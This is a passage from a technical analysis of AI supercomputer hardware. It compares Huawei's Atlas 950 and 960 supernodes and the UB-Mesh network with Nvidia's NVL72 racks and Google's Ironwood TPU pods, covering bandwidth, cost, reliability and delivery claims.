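The distinction matters because main memory is much slower than HBM. At the page's top speed of 6,400 million transfers per second, each slot can deliver at most 51 GB/s. Together, the 192 slots would give each NPU in the cabinet about 154 GB/s, 1/26 of its own HBM bandwidth. That is fast enough to store key-value caches between requests, as CloudMatrix does in its caching pool, but far too slow for weights that the chips read at every step.

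### Huawei's performance claims

Xu also predicted that the 8,192-chip machine would train a model at 4.91 million tokens per second, 17 times the rate of the 384-chip supernode, and generate 19.6 million tokens per second, 26.5 times the smaller machine's rate. He did not say which models the figures were for.

The new machine would have 21.3 times as many chips, so these predictions imply that each 950DT trains about 20% more slowly than a 910C, which fits its lower BF16 speed. For inference, each chip would produce 2,390 tokens per second, 24% more than a 910C. That implies a rate of about 1,930 for the 910C, close to the 1,943 that Zuo and colleagues measured in decode. If the rates per chip hold at the smaller size, a 1,024-chip machine would train about twice as fast as CloudMatrix 384 and generate tokens about 3.3 times as fast.

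In June 2026, Huawei's cloud division announced its AI Cluster Service with a claimed throughput of 5 million tokens per second across 1,000 chips (Huawei, 2026). That is 5,000 per chip, twice Xu's prediction. Huawei also promises less than 10 milliseconds per token. It doesn't specify the model or length of text, and it may not mean that the service achieves both figures at once. On CloudMatrix, tightening the limit on time per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds cut throughput per chip by 72%.

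TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports a more modest comparison, in which Huawei claims that better scheduling, caching and algorithms raise token throughput by 20% over its previous generation of infrastructure. Huawei also says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and resume within 10 minutes of a failure. None of Huawei's figures comes with enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

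### From Barcelona to the cloud

Huawei showed the Atlas 950 to foreign buyers in March 2026 at Mobile World Congress, the telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. The plan had not changed by then. Techzine described a system with up to 8,192 NPUs in 128 compute cabinets and 32 communications cabinets, with a commercial launch planned for the fourth quarter.

Huawei first showed a real machine publicly in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. A few days earlier, Li (2026) had reported the plan in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. The machine on display had 16 compute cabinets and 1,024 chips, and 陶 describes it as expandable to 8,192 chips.

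At its annual conference in September, Huawei said Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. That was slightly ahead of Xu's schedule, though at the smaller size. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes the system behind the cloud service as a 1,024-chip cluster. The service opened to customers in China on 30 September and to customers abroad on 30 November.

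ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) lists one of the first installations, a liquid-cooled cluster with room for up to 1,024 chips that Huawei and China Telecom started in Shanghai in September. Another early cluster, in the southern port of Shantou, began operating in November. It cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and stands beside a landing station for undersea cables because its operator plans to process foreign users' requests in China and send back the answers.

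### Whether anyone has an 8,192-chip machine

No public report up to early December 2026 describes a delivered Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips. Huawei could still meet Xu's end-of-year deadline, but its recent material suggests it won't. Its product page lists the 1,024-chip version as the largest SuperPoD. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, also gives a maximum of 1,024 chips for the 950 generation, and 4,096 for its successor, the Atlas 960. A year earlier Xu had promised 15,488 chips for the Atlas 960, so Huawei has scaled back both machines.

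Huawei Cloud had made the same promise for its rental service in *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025), saying it would upgrade its supernode from 384 chips to 8,192. The service that opened in September 2026 uses the 1,024-chip system.

Promotional material and press reports still use the larger number. In October the ChinaTechNews article *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) described a design for up to 8,192 chips with a peak of 2 EFLOPS in FP4 and 256 TB of memory, but those speed and memory figures are for the 1,024-chip version. Each chip would run at an eighth of its advertised speed if 8,192 of them delivered only 2 EFLOPS. The machine Huawei planned to exhibit in Jinan that month also had 1,024 chips.

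Huawei does not explain the lower limit on its product page. One possible cause is a shortage of HBM, since 8,192 chips with 144 GB each would use as much as twelve of the machines now on sale. Another possible cause is the network. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's design for 8,192 chips connects eight groups of 1,024 through an additional layer of switches, so the current product corresponds to one of those groups.

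Customers can still build larger clusters by connecting several supernodes over a slower network. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre that DeepSeek is building. That would take at least 157 supernodes of the size Huawei now sells, compared with 20 of the size Xu announced.

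## How the chips of the Atlas 950 are connected

In CloudMatrix 384, all traffic between nodes passes through switches. For larger supernodes, Huawei's engineers designed UB-Mesh, a network in which most links run directly from chip to chip. Its groups of 64, 1,024 and 8,192 chips match, respectively, the Atlas 950's cabinet, the largest version on sale and the version Xu first announced. Epoch AI treats UB-Mesh as the Atlas 950's network, but Huawei's product page doesn't give the network's shape, and the cabling it describes differs from the published UB-Mesh design.

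### One protocol for every component

According to Liao and colleagues, GPU systems typically use PCIe between CPUs and GPUs, NVLink between the GPUs in a server, and InfiniBand or a similar network between servers. UnifiedBus replaces all of these with a single protocol. NPUs, CPUs and small switches contain the same type of controller, so data never needs converting from one protocol to another. Engineers can also decide how to divide an NPU's links between CPUs and other NPUs.

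01.me's *a story of unified bus* (2025), by an engineer who worked on the early design, describes the design's aim as combining a bus with a network. A bus such as PCIe lets devices share one set of memory addresses and respond very quickly, but only over short distances. A network can connect tens of thousands of machines but takes microseconds or longer. CloudMatrix's direct reads and writes between nodes follow this idea. The receiving node's CPU takes no part in the transfer, so the sender can attach an 8-byte value that also triggers a notification to the receiving program, which would not otherwise notice the new data.

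*OpenURMA* (Bojie Li, 2026) builds an open version of UnifiedBus from Huawei's public specification and compares it with RDMA. An RDMA adapter is a separate device that communicates with the processor over PCIe. Fetching 64 bytes from another machine through one takes about 2 microseconds, including 1.5 for four trips across PCIe and only 0.2 on the wire. UnifiedBus puts the controller on the processor's internal bus, so an ordinary load instruction can start the request. In Li's simulation of two machines, the fetch took 0.5 microseconds with UnifiedBus and 2.2 with RDMA. The processor has to wait for a load to return, so large transfers still go through queues.

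UnifiedBus also needs less memory for its connections than RDMA does. An RDMA adapter stores a record for each pairing of a local program with a remote endpoint. With 1,024 of each, the records take up 537 MB, more than the adapter can hold. UnifiedBus keeps one record per program and one per remote machine, about 110 KB in total.

Li's figures come from a simulation, not from Huawei's chips, and two machines are much easier to connect than a supernode. Eric Xu said the delay between NPUs in different cabinets is 2.1 microseconds. Light takes about 1 microsecond to travel through 200 metres of fibre, the range Huawei claims, so on the longest links the light's travel time alone would account for about half the delay.

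Optical links also fail more often than copper ones. Xu said the hardware detects a fault on an optical path and switches to another on a scale of 100 nanoseconds. At 840 GB/s, a chip sends only 84 KB in 100 nanoseconds, and the protocol resends whatever is lost. The product page lists "2+2" protection between cabinets, which probably means two working paths and two spares. If some of a link's lanes fail, the link keeps running on the others. Xu claimed that these measures make optical connections 100 times more reliable, but he gave no failure counts.

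### From one board to 8,192 chips

UnifiedBus can run on networks of different shapes. *UBEP* (2026), which describes communication software for Huawei's supernodes, mentions both mesh and Clos networks. UB-Mesh combines a mesh with a layer of switches at the top.

Liao and colleagues start with a board of eight NPUs, each with a direct link to the other seven. A rack holds eight of these boards. Each NPU also has a direct link to the NPU in the same position on every other board, which makes the rack an 8 × 8 mesh. Every NPU can forward data for others.

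Each rack has 72 small switches that link the NPUs to the CPUs and connect the rack to other racks. Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 NPUs, arranged in a 4 × 4 grid. Direct cables connect each rack to the three others in its row and the three others in its column. The designers chose groups of four because powered copper cables have limited reach.

Eight pods make up the full supernode of 8,192 NPUs. At this level, the racks connect through a layer of large switches instead of a mesh. Cloud companies often divide a supernode among several customers, and switches let them do this without giving any customer a poorly connected set of racks.

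Each chip has less bandwidth to chips that are farther away. An NPU has 72 lanes, the units that make up its links. By default, 16 lead out of the rack and the other 56 connect the NPU to its 14 neighbours, with four lanes to each. The 64 NPUs in a rack therefore have 1,024 outgoing lanes in total. The rack's six links to other racks use 128 lanes each, which leaves 256 for the large switches. The table shows the resulting bandwidth per chip, assuming that the 72 lanes together carry the 1 TB/s that Xu announced.

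| Links to | Group size | Lanes per chip | Bandwidth per chip, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the same board | 8 | 28 | 389 GB/s |
| Chips on other boards in the rack | 64 | 28 | 389 GB/s |
| Other racks in the pod | 1,024 | 12 | 167 GB/s |
| Other pods | 8,192 | 4 | 56 GB/s |

By this estimate, a chip would have less bandwidth to other pods than the 100 GB/s of a single port on a high-end network adapter. The largest UB-Mesh would still use one protocol and one set of memory addresses, but its outermost layer would be no faster than an ordinary scale-out network.

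### Using every path, and a spare chip

A mesh has many routes between any two chips, and a network that always uses the shortest one leaves most of its links idle. Two chips on the same board share a direct link of four lanes, or 56 GB/s. Liao and colleagues describe all-path routing, which lets the sender also pass data through each of the six other chips on the board. That raises the limit to 389 GB/s if those chips aren't using the links themselves.

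The sender chooses the route and writes it into an 8-byte header, which each chip along the way reads to find where to forward the packet. Addresses follow the physical layout of pods, racks and boards, so a chip needs only a small table to look them up. Longer routes create a risk of deadlock, in which packets wait for one another in a circle and none can move. The designers prevent this by restricting which routes packets may combine and giving each link two queues. When a link fails, the chips at its ends directly notify the chips that use it, so the notice doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

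Each rack also has a 65th NPU, which connects to the other 64 through the small switches. If one of the 64 fails, the management system activates the spare and redirects the failed chip's links to it. Data for the spare takes an extra step through a switch, but the job still has 64 working chips. The Atlas 950's product page lists 64 NPUs per cabinet and doesn't mention a spare.

### The traffic behind the design

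UB-Mesh gives nearby chips the most bandwidth because Huawei expects them to exchange the most data. Liao and colleagues analysed the training traffic of an in-house mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters.

| Type of parallelism | Data per transfer | Transfers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 360 MB | 4,992 | 1,755 GB | 52.9% |
| Sequence | 180 or 360 MB | 6,656 | 1,462.5 GB | 44.1% |
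| Expert | 10.5 MB | 4,992 | 51.2 GB | 1.5% |
| Data | 711.75 MB | 64 | 44.5 GB | 1.3% |
| Pipeline | 192 MB | 26 | 4.9 GB | 0.1% |

(The paper prints 1,775 GB for tensor parallelism, but its other figures give 1,755.)

Tensor parallelism usually runs within groups of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, which fit in one rack. If 97% of the traffic can stay between neighbouring chips, paying for full bandwidth between distant ones is mostly a waste.

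### Simulated speeds and estimated costs

The published training speeds come from a simulator that Huawei adjusted to match prototype hardware it had built. The costs and failure rates are the company's internal estimates. The paper reports no measured training run on a full UB-Mesh machine.

The simulations covered 8,192 NPUs and texts of 8,000 to 10 million tokens. Racks wired as a mesh reached 93.2% to 95.9% of the speed of racks that sent all traffic through switches. The mesh between racks had a smaller effect, slowing a model resembling GPT-4 by 0.73% when data took only the shortest path and by 0.46% when it could also take detours and use the large switches. Doubling the bandwidth between racks from 16 to 32 lanes per chip sped up training on long texts by only 1.85%.

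Liao and colleagues estimate that the system uses 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than one with a non-blocking Clos network, which divides its purchase cost by 2.46 and cuts its running costs by about 35%. After allowing for its slightly lower speed, they calculate that it delivers 2.04 times as much training per dollar.

Much of that advantage comes from the choice of baseline, a network that accounts for two-thirds of the system's cost. The paper also considers a cheaper design that keeps the mesh inside each rack and uses switches between racks. That design costs only 1.18 times as much to buy as UB-Mesh.

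UB-Mesh is also more reliable by the paper's estimates. Liao and colleagues expect a network failure every 98.5 hours, compared with every 13.8 hours for the Clos network, where optical links cause most of the failures. But they estimate only 1.55 optical failures a year for UB-Mesh and 574 for the Clos network. UB-Mesh has 7% as many optical modules, so at the same failure rate per module it would have about 40 optical failures a year. Its network would then fail about every 69 hours, still a fifth as often as the Clos network.

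### When the traffic is not local

The traffic table describes one model trained in one way. Expert parallelism makes up 1.5% of that model's traffic, and the mixture-of-experts models in the simulations have only 16 or 32 experts. With one expert on each chip, the 384 experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill six racks, and on average five of the six experts a token uses would be in a different rack from the token. Expert parallelism can also replace tensor parallelism, and most of the traffic is then no longer local. CloudMatrix largely makes this replacement when it spreads a model over 320 dies for decode.

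Liao and colleagues discuss models with many experts but don't test one. They propose splitting all-to-all traffic over several paths, and sending a token only once to each group of chips that needs it, copying it there, and adding the experts' results together before returning them. In the six-rack example, this would cut the average number of copies of each token that leave the rack from 5 to 3.3, if the router picks experts at random. A small coprocessor in each NPU would handle the transfers, leaving the main cores free to compute.

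It is hard to judge whether this would be enough because, as Epoch AI points out, Huawei doesn't publish the bisection bandwidth of the Atlas 950. Huawei advertises 1.72 PB/s for 1,024 chips on its product page, but that figure is 1,024 times the 1.68 TB/s that each chip can send and receive in total, so it doesn't measure how much data can cross the machine.

The lane counts in the paper give a rough estimate of the bandwidth between the two halves of a pod. If a pod is split into halves of eight racks each, 16 of the links between racks connect them. These links have 2,048 lanes in total, or four for each of the 512 chips in one half, which is 5.6% of what a non-blocking network would provide. For the pod's 1,024 chips, that is about 28 TB/s in one direction, compared with 75 TB/s for the 384 chips of CloudMatrix. Routing some traffic through the large switches could double the pod's figure.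 At 8,192 chips, the bandwidth between halves would again be four lanes per chip.

Such a network could still support wide expert parallelism in training. A 950DT running at its full FP8 speed needs about 150 GB/s for V4-Pro's expert traffic, by DeepSeek's rule of 6.1 TFLOPS per GB/s. If the experts are spread evenly over the machine, about half of that traffic crosses the middle, so each chip needs 75 GB/s there but has 56. The chips could therefore run at up to about 74% of their peak before the network limited them, and few real workloads reach that level. This assumes that the load is even, that no other traffic crosses the middle, and that the software can hide all the communication behind computation. Decode uses smaller batches, which leave less computation to hide communication behind, so the extra steps across a mesh matter more. Huawei has published no decode results for a mesh.

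### Copper in the paper, fibre in the product

In their paper, Liao and colleagues planned a network that used mostly copper cables. Passive copper inside the cabinets would make up 87% of the cables, powered copper between neighbouring cabinets 7%, and fibre the remaining 6%. The Atlas 950 on sale uses fibre for all links between cabinets. Xu said this was because copper can join at most two cabinets. The paper's design relied on copper to connect rows of four.

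The links inside the cabinet can still be copper. But if fibre replaces the powered copper, the optical share rises from 6% to 13%. The savings would then be smaller than in the paper, and the network's reliability would depend more on Huawei's new protection for optical links.

The machine Xu announced may also have had more switches than the paper's design. By the lane counts above, 128 racks would need only 64 of the large 512-lane switches. Xu's plan included 32 cabinets for communications equipment, so each cabinet would hold only two switches, whereas each CloudMatrix switch rack holds 28 switch chips.

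### The Atlas 960 and near-packaged optics

Huawei relies even more on optical links in its next supernode. The 15,488-chip Atlas 960 that Xu described in 2025 was to fill 220 cabinets and go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei instead presented a 4,096-chip version. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), which carries the company's announcement, calls it the Atlas 960E, so a larger Atlas 960 may still follow. The 960E peaks at 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 EFLOPS in FP4, the same totals Xu had promised for the Atlas 950, which uses twice as many chips (8,192).

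The main change is near-packaged optics (NPO). In most systems, electrical signals travel from the chip along copper paths on the circuit board to a pluggable module at the board's edge, which turns them into light. At high speeds the copper weakens the signals, and driving them along it takes power. NPO moves the conversion to within a few centimetres of the chip, as 董 and 白 explain. The optical engine that does the conversion remains a separate part outside the chip's package.

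Huawei calls its optical engine Hi-ONE. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Unveils the Industry's First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026), it has 36 channels and is the first of its kind to include its own light source. The built-in laser removes the need for an external one but places a heat-sensitive part near a hot processor. TechNode's *Huawei showcases a 7.2Tbps near-package optics module for AI infrastructure* (2026) gives the capacity as 7.2 terabits per second, which works out to 200 gigabits per second for each channel. The LiveNews.co.nz article mistakenly gives the capacity in terabytes, which makes it eight times too high.

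Huawei says that 5,500 of these engines do the work of 48,000 conventional modules of 800 gigabits per second. TechNode gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits better because it gives the modules about the same total capacity as the engines, 38 to 40 petabits per second. Huawei also claims that the change saves more than 550 kW, doubles the time between faults and brings availability to 99.8%. The power saving is about 134 W per chip, and the total is nearly as much as a whole CloudMatrix 384 draws. How often the machine could fail at 99.8% availability depends on the repair time. It could fail every 108 hours if repairs took 13 minutes, the fastest that Liao and colleagues consider, but only about every 26 days if they took 75 minutes.

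All these savings are relative to the same machine with conventional optical modules, not to a mostly copper network like the one in the UB-Mesh paper. The Atlas 960E has about 9.7 terabits per second of optical capacity per chip, compared with about 7.2 in CloudMatrix. Huawei has therefore made optical links more efficient rather than avoiding them, as the UB-Mesh paper proposed.

Customers can build larger clusters by connecting several of these supernodes over UnifiedBus or Ethernet. *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026) gives a limit of 512,000 chips with two layers of switches, or 1 million with a more elaborate layout. Huawei plans to release the first version of the chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, so customers cannot yet test these claims.

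## Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs and its successors

Nvidia's supernode fits in a single rack, whereas Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 takes up sixteen. The GB200 NVL72, announced in March 2024, joins 72 Blackwell GPUs with copper cables and one layer of switches. Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, still has 72 GPUs.

### Inside the Blackwell rack

The rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to *Hardware*, Nvidia's guide to its own version of the machine. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and two Grace CPUs, Nvidia's general-purpose processors, so the rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total. Ten compute trays sit above the switch trays and eight below, and each compute tray draws about 7 kW, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300*.

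Nvidia lists 13.4 TB of HBM for the rack, or 186 GB per GPU, and a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s per GPU. The HBM can hold eight copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 8-bit weights, but training the model would take about twice as much. The CPUs add 17 TB of slower memory.

Nvidia's headline figure of 1,440 PFLOPS in FP4 assumes sparsity, a technique in which developers set half the weights to zero and the chip skips them. Without sparsity, the rack peaks at 720 PFLOPS in FP4, 360 in FP8 and 180 in BF16. Each of the 72 GPUs therefore peaks at 2.5 PFLOPS in BF16, 3.3 times as much as Huawei's 910C.

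The rack draws about 120 kW and weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar. An ordinary CPU rack supports up to 12 kW and an air-cooled H100 rack about 40 kW, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so the new rack needs liquid cooling. Liquid flows through metal plates attached to the GPUs and CPUs, and fans cool the remaining parts.

Eight power shelves convert the building's supply to about 50 volts and feed it to the trays through a metal bar. At that voltage, the rack's 120 kW is a current of 2,400 amps. The eight shelves can supply 264 kW, so the rack can keep running if half of them fail. Many data centres can't deliver 120 kW to one rack, and Nvidia also designed a version that spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks.

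### How all 72 GPUs send at full speed

Each GPU has 18 ports for NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips. Each port carries 50 GB/s in each direction, for a total of 900 GB/s each way per GPU. Nvidia advertises 1.8 TB/s per GPU and 130 TB/s per rack, counting both directions. The nine switch trays contain 18 switch chips with 72 ports each. Every GPU has one link to every switch chip, according to FiberMall, a supplier of network parts.

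A GPU can split its data into 18 streams and send one through each switch chip. Each switch chip has a port for every GPU and can take in and pass on 50 GB/s from each of the 72 GPUs at once. The network is therefore non-blocking, meaning all the GPUs can send at their full 900 GB/s at the same time. Each stream passes through only one switch chip to reach any other GPU, so programmers don't have to worry about which chips are neighbours, as they do with a mesh. If an operator spread the 384 experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the rack, each GPU would hold five or six of them, and all the expert traffic would stay on the fast network.

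Nvidia says NVLink can connect up to 576 GPUs, but this wiring already uses every port on the switches. Connecting more GPUs in a non-blocking network would require a second layer of switches. The first layer would have to reserve half its ports for links to the second, so the network would need three times as many switch chips per GPU.

### Leaving the rack

Outside the rack, a GB200 GPU has one network port of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, which is an eighteenth of its NVLink speed. The later GB300 version, with faster Blackwell Ultra GPUs, doubles this to 100 GB/s, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). That is a ninth of its NVLink speed. The network outside the rack is slower mainly because joining tens of thousands of GPUs at NVLink speed would cost more than the GPUs themselves.

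### What Nvidia gains from copper

An NVLink lane runs at 200 gigabits per second, so a 50 GB/s link needs two lanes in each direction. Each lane needs its own pair of wires, which makes 5,184 pairs for the whole rack. The trade publication DCD reports that the rack has about two miles of cabling, which works out to an average of 62 cm per pair. Putting the switch trays in the middle of the rack keeps the wires within the one-metre reach of passive copper.

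Copper's short reach also explains why the rack is so dense. All 72 GPUs have to sit close to the switches, which concentrates 120 kW in one cabinet. Huawei could spread its chips over many cabinets because it used optical fibre.

TechRadar reports that copper saves 20 kW compared with optics, a sixth of the rack's power. That is about 8 W for each end of the 1,296 links, which is plausible for an optical transceiver. Copper also avoids the delay of converting signals to light and back. A signal crosses 62 cm in a few nanoseconds, though the switch and the software add much more delay. Copper links fail less often than optical ones.

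### Trouble with the first racks

In November 2024 The Information reported that the racks were overheating and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. Two months later it reported that the first deliveries still overheated and had faulty connections between chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. By May 2025, according to the Financial Times, the rack makers had dealt with the overheating, leaks and connection faults, and were increasing deliveries.

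Nvidia removed the cables from inside the trays for Vera Rubin. It claims that this makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster and that technicians can work on a switch tray without stopping the rack, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

### Vera Rubin

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The table compares it with the GB200 rack, using Nvidia's current specifications without sparsity.

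| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM per GPU | 186 GB | 288 GB | 1.5× |
| HBM bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4× |
| Peak in BF16, per rack | 180 PFLOPS | 288 PFLOPS | 1.6× |
| Peak in FP8, per rack | 360 PFLOPS | 1,260 PFLOPS | 3.5× |
| Peak in FP4, per rack | 720 PFLOPS | 2,520 PFLOPS | 3.5× |
| Link bandwidth per GPU, one way | 0.9 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | 1.7× |
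| Bandwidth between racks per GPU, one way | 50 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 4× |

Two of these figures are lower than Nvidia first announced. In January 2026 the company promised 1.8 TB/s of link bandwidth per GPU, twice Blackwell's, by doubling the number of links to 36. Tom's Hardware put the rack's total at 260 TB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia's product page now lists 216 TB/s, 17% less, although an Nvidia datasheet still has the old figure. The lower figure is probably right, because the same page also lists a lower memory bandwidth than before. Nvidia had aimed for 22 TB/s per GPU, but SemiAnalysis reported that memory makers were struggling to reach the required speed, and it expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s.

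The new switches can also do some of the arithmetic, according to Converge Digest. In an all-reduce, the switch can add the partial answers and send back the sum, so each GPU sends its data only once. In the earlier example of eight chips running Llama 3.1 405B, this would cut the data each chip sends from 470 MB to 268 MB.

Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin generates up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 rack, at a tenth of the cost per token. These are projections for one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, with long prompts and fast responses for each user. No hardware figure in the table rises nearly tenfold, so much of the gain must come from software and from choosing a response speed at which the older rack performs badly. The claim that Vera Rubin can train a large model with a quarter as many GPUs is closer to the 3.5-fold rise in peak speed. *Vera Rubin NVL72* offers a more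 cautious guess that, without special tuning, most existing workloads will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on a GB300 rack.

Nvidia does not list the new rack's power draw. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had raised each GPU's power limit by 500 W to 2,300 W, which would come to 166 kW per rack before counting the CPUs and switches. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kW of site power per GPU. If every GPU ran at its limit, only 200 W per GPU would be left for the rest of the site, so operators would probably have to run many GPUs below that limit.

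### Shipments by December 2026

Nvidia said in November that Vera Rubin had shipped. Its results, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, list Vera Rubin racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

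Nvidia executive Ian Buck said on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). That is at least 72,000 GPUs a month, which need 576,000 stacks of HBM4.

The bank Nomura has nevertheless cut its estimate of 2026 Rubin deliveries to 1.63 million chips because of production constraints, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Even the reduced number would fill about 22,600 racks, many more than Nvidia could have shipped since the summer at 1,000 a month. Either the real rate is far higher, or Nomura's total includes chips not yet in racks.

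### One name for two machines

In 2025, Nvidia presented its Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144 because it was counting logic dies, and each of the rack's 72 GPUs has two. In January 2026, the company went back to counting whole GPUs and renamed the rack NVL72, without changing the number of chips. Huawei's 2025 comparison of the Atlas 950 with the "NVL144" refers to this rack.

NVL144 now refers to a planned rack with 144 GPUs. NVL576 has also changed meaning, from a single rack of 144 GPUs with four dies each to eight connected racks of 72 GPUs each.

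### Rubin Ultra and the delayed Kyber rack

Nvidia planned to put its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, into the new 144-GPU rack, Kyber, in 2027. Kyber's compute trays stand upright and plug into one side of a large circuit board called the midplane, with the switch trays on the other side.

According to 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, the midplane has 78 layers, made by pressing together three boards of 26 layers each. Its copper lines are at most 25 micrometres wide. Ordinary cabling would take more than 20,000 cables and make the rack over 30% heavier. The number of cables fits Nvidia's earlier design, since 144 GPUs with 36 links each and four wire pairs per link would need 20,736 pairs.

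In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems manufacturing the midplane had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. It also said Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap that placed two 72-GPU racks back to back, because cloud companies objected to the unusual design and the work of maintaining it. The eight-rack NVL576 might also arrive late or only in small numbers. It relies on co-packaged optics, which convert signals to light inside the switch chip's package, closer to the chip than in Huawei's Atlas 960E.

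Nvidia denied the reported delay to its Kyber rack and said its plans had not changed, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). A few days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November Nvidia again said its roadmap was on track. The press reports of a delay, including *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026), all rely on a single source, SemiAnalysis's posts.

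SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with about half the performance. Nvidia had announced 100 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1 TB of memory for the larger chip. Half of that compute would only match the 50 PFLOPS that Nvidia advertises for the ordinary Rubin. If the memory is also halved, each chip would have about 500 GB, or 1.7 times Rubin's 288 GB. Rubin Ultra would then mainly improve decode and other work that depends on memory.

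### Feynman and AMD's rack

Feynman, the generation after Rubin, should arrive in 2028. Epoch AI expects it to stack logic dies, using a newer TSMC process. Two layers would give more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process used for Rubin. SemiAnalysis expects NVLink switches with co-packaged optics to be ready for Feynman, which would let Nvidia's fast network extend farther than copper allows. If Kyber does slip to 2028, it would come out at about the same time as Feynman.

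AMD's competing rack, Helios, also connects 72 GPUs. AMD announced 432 GB of HBM4 per GPU, 50% more than Rubin has, and planned to start deliveries in the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia asked for faster memory to catch up with AMD's chip, and Tom's Hardware links the higher power limit to competition with AMD. SemiAnalysis also thinks the trouble with Kyber gives AMD's next generation, the MI500X, a chance to connect more GPUs on its fast network than Rubin Ultra can.

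## Google's TPU pods and Amazon's Trainium clusters

Google calls a supernode of its TPUs (tensor processing units) a pod. The current pod, Ironwood, connects 9,216 chips in 144 racks over one fast network, while Nvidia's fast network covers a single rack. Huawei first announced 8,192 chips for its Atlas 950. Ironwood opened to cloud customers in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), lists earlier pods with 4,096 chips in 2021 and 8,960 in 2023.

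### Cubes of 64 chips

An Ironwood chip has two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, which hold 192 GB and deliver 7.3 TB/s. It peaks at 2.3 PFLOPS in BF16, slightly less than a Blackwell GPU, and at 4.6 PFLOPS in FP8. It has no FP4 circuits, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Software treats its two dies as separate devices, as it does with Huawei's 910C. Each chip has six links of 100 GB/s, or 600 GB/s one way. Google advertises this as 9.6 terabits per second by adding both directions together.

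Four chips and a host CPU share a board, and 16 boards fit in a rack. Google wires the rack's 64 chips electrically as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. The chips on the outside of the cube have links left over, 16 on each face, and these 96 links leave the rack as optical fibre. *TPU v4* (2023), the paper that introduced this design, explains that Google chose this size because an 8 × 8 × 8 cube would have needed several racks, and optical links cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones.

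The cubes keep the number of optical parts low. Each cube has 96 optical links for its 64 chips, or 1.5 per chip, whereas CloudMatrix 384 uses 14 transceivers per chip, each half as fast as one of Google's links.

A full pod peaks at 21.3 EFLOPS in BF16 and 42.5 EFLOPS in FP8, and has 1.77 PB of HBM. At 40% utilisation in BF16, one pod could do the arithmetic for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 13 days.

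Jouppi and colleagues give the pod's power only relative to older pods. Its thermal limit is 1.8 times that of the 2023 pod. Its peak speed per watt is 2.8 times as high in BF16 and 5.6 times as high in FP8, which the older chip could only run at its BF16 speed. Google's deal with the AI company Anthropic allows a rough estimate in watts. The deal covered up to 1 million TPUs and more than 1 GW of capacity in 2026, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic 扩大谷歌云 TPU 使用 赋能下一代 Claude 模型* (2026). That suggests about 1 kW per chip including cooling, or about 9 MW for a pod.

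### Switches made of mirrors

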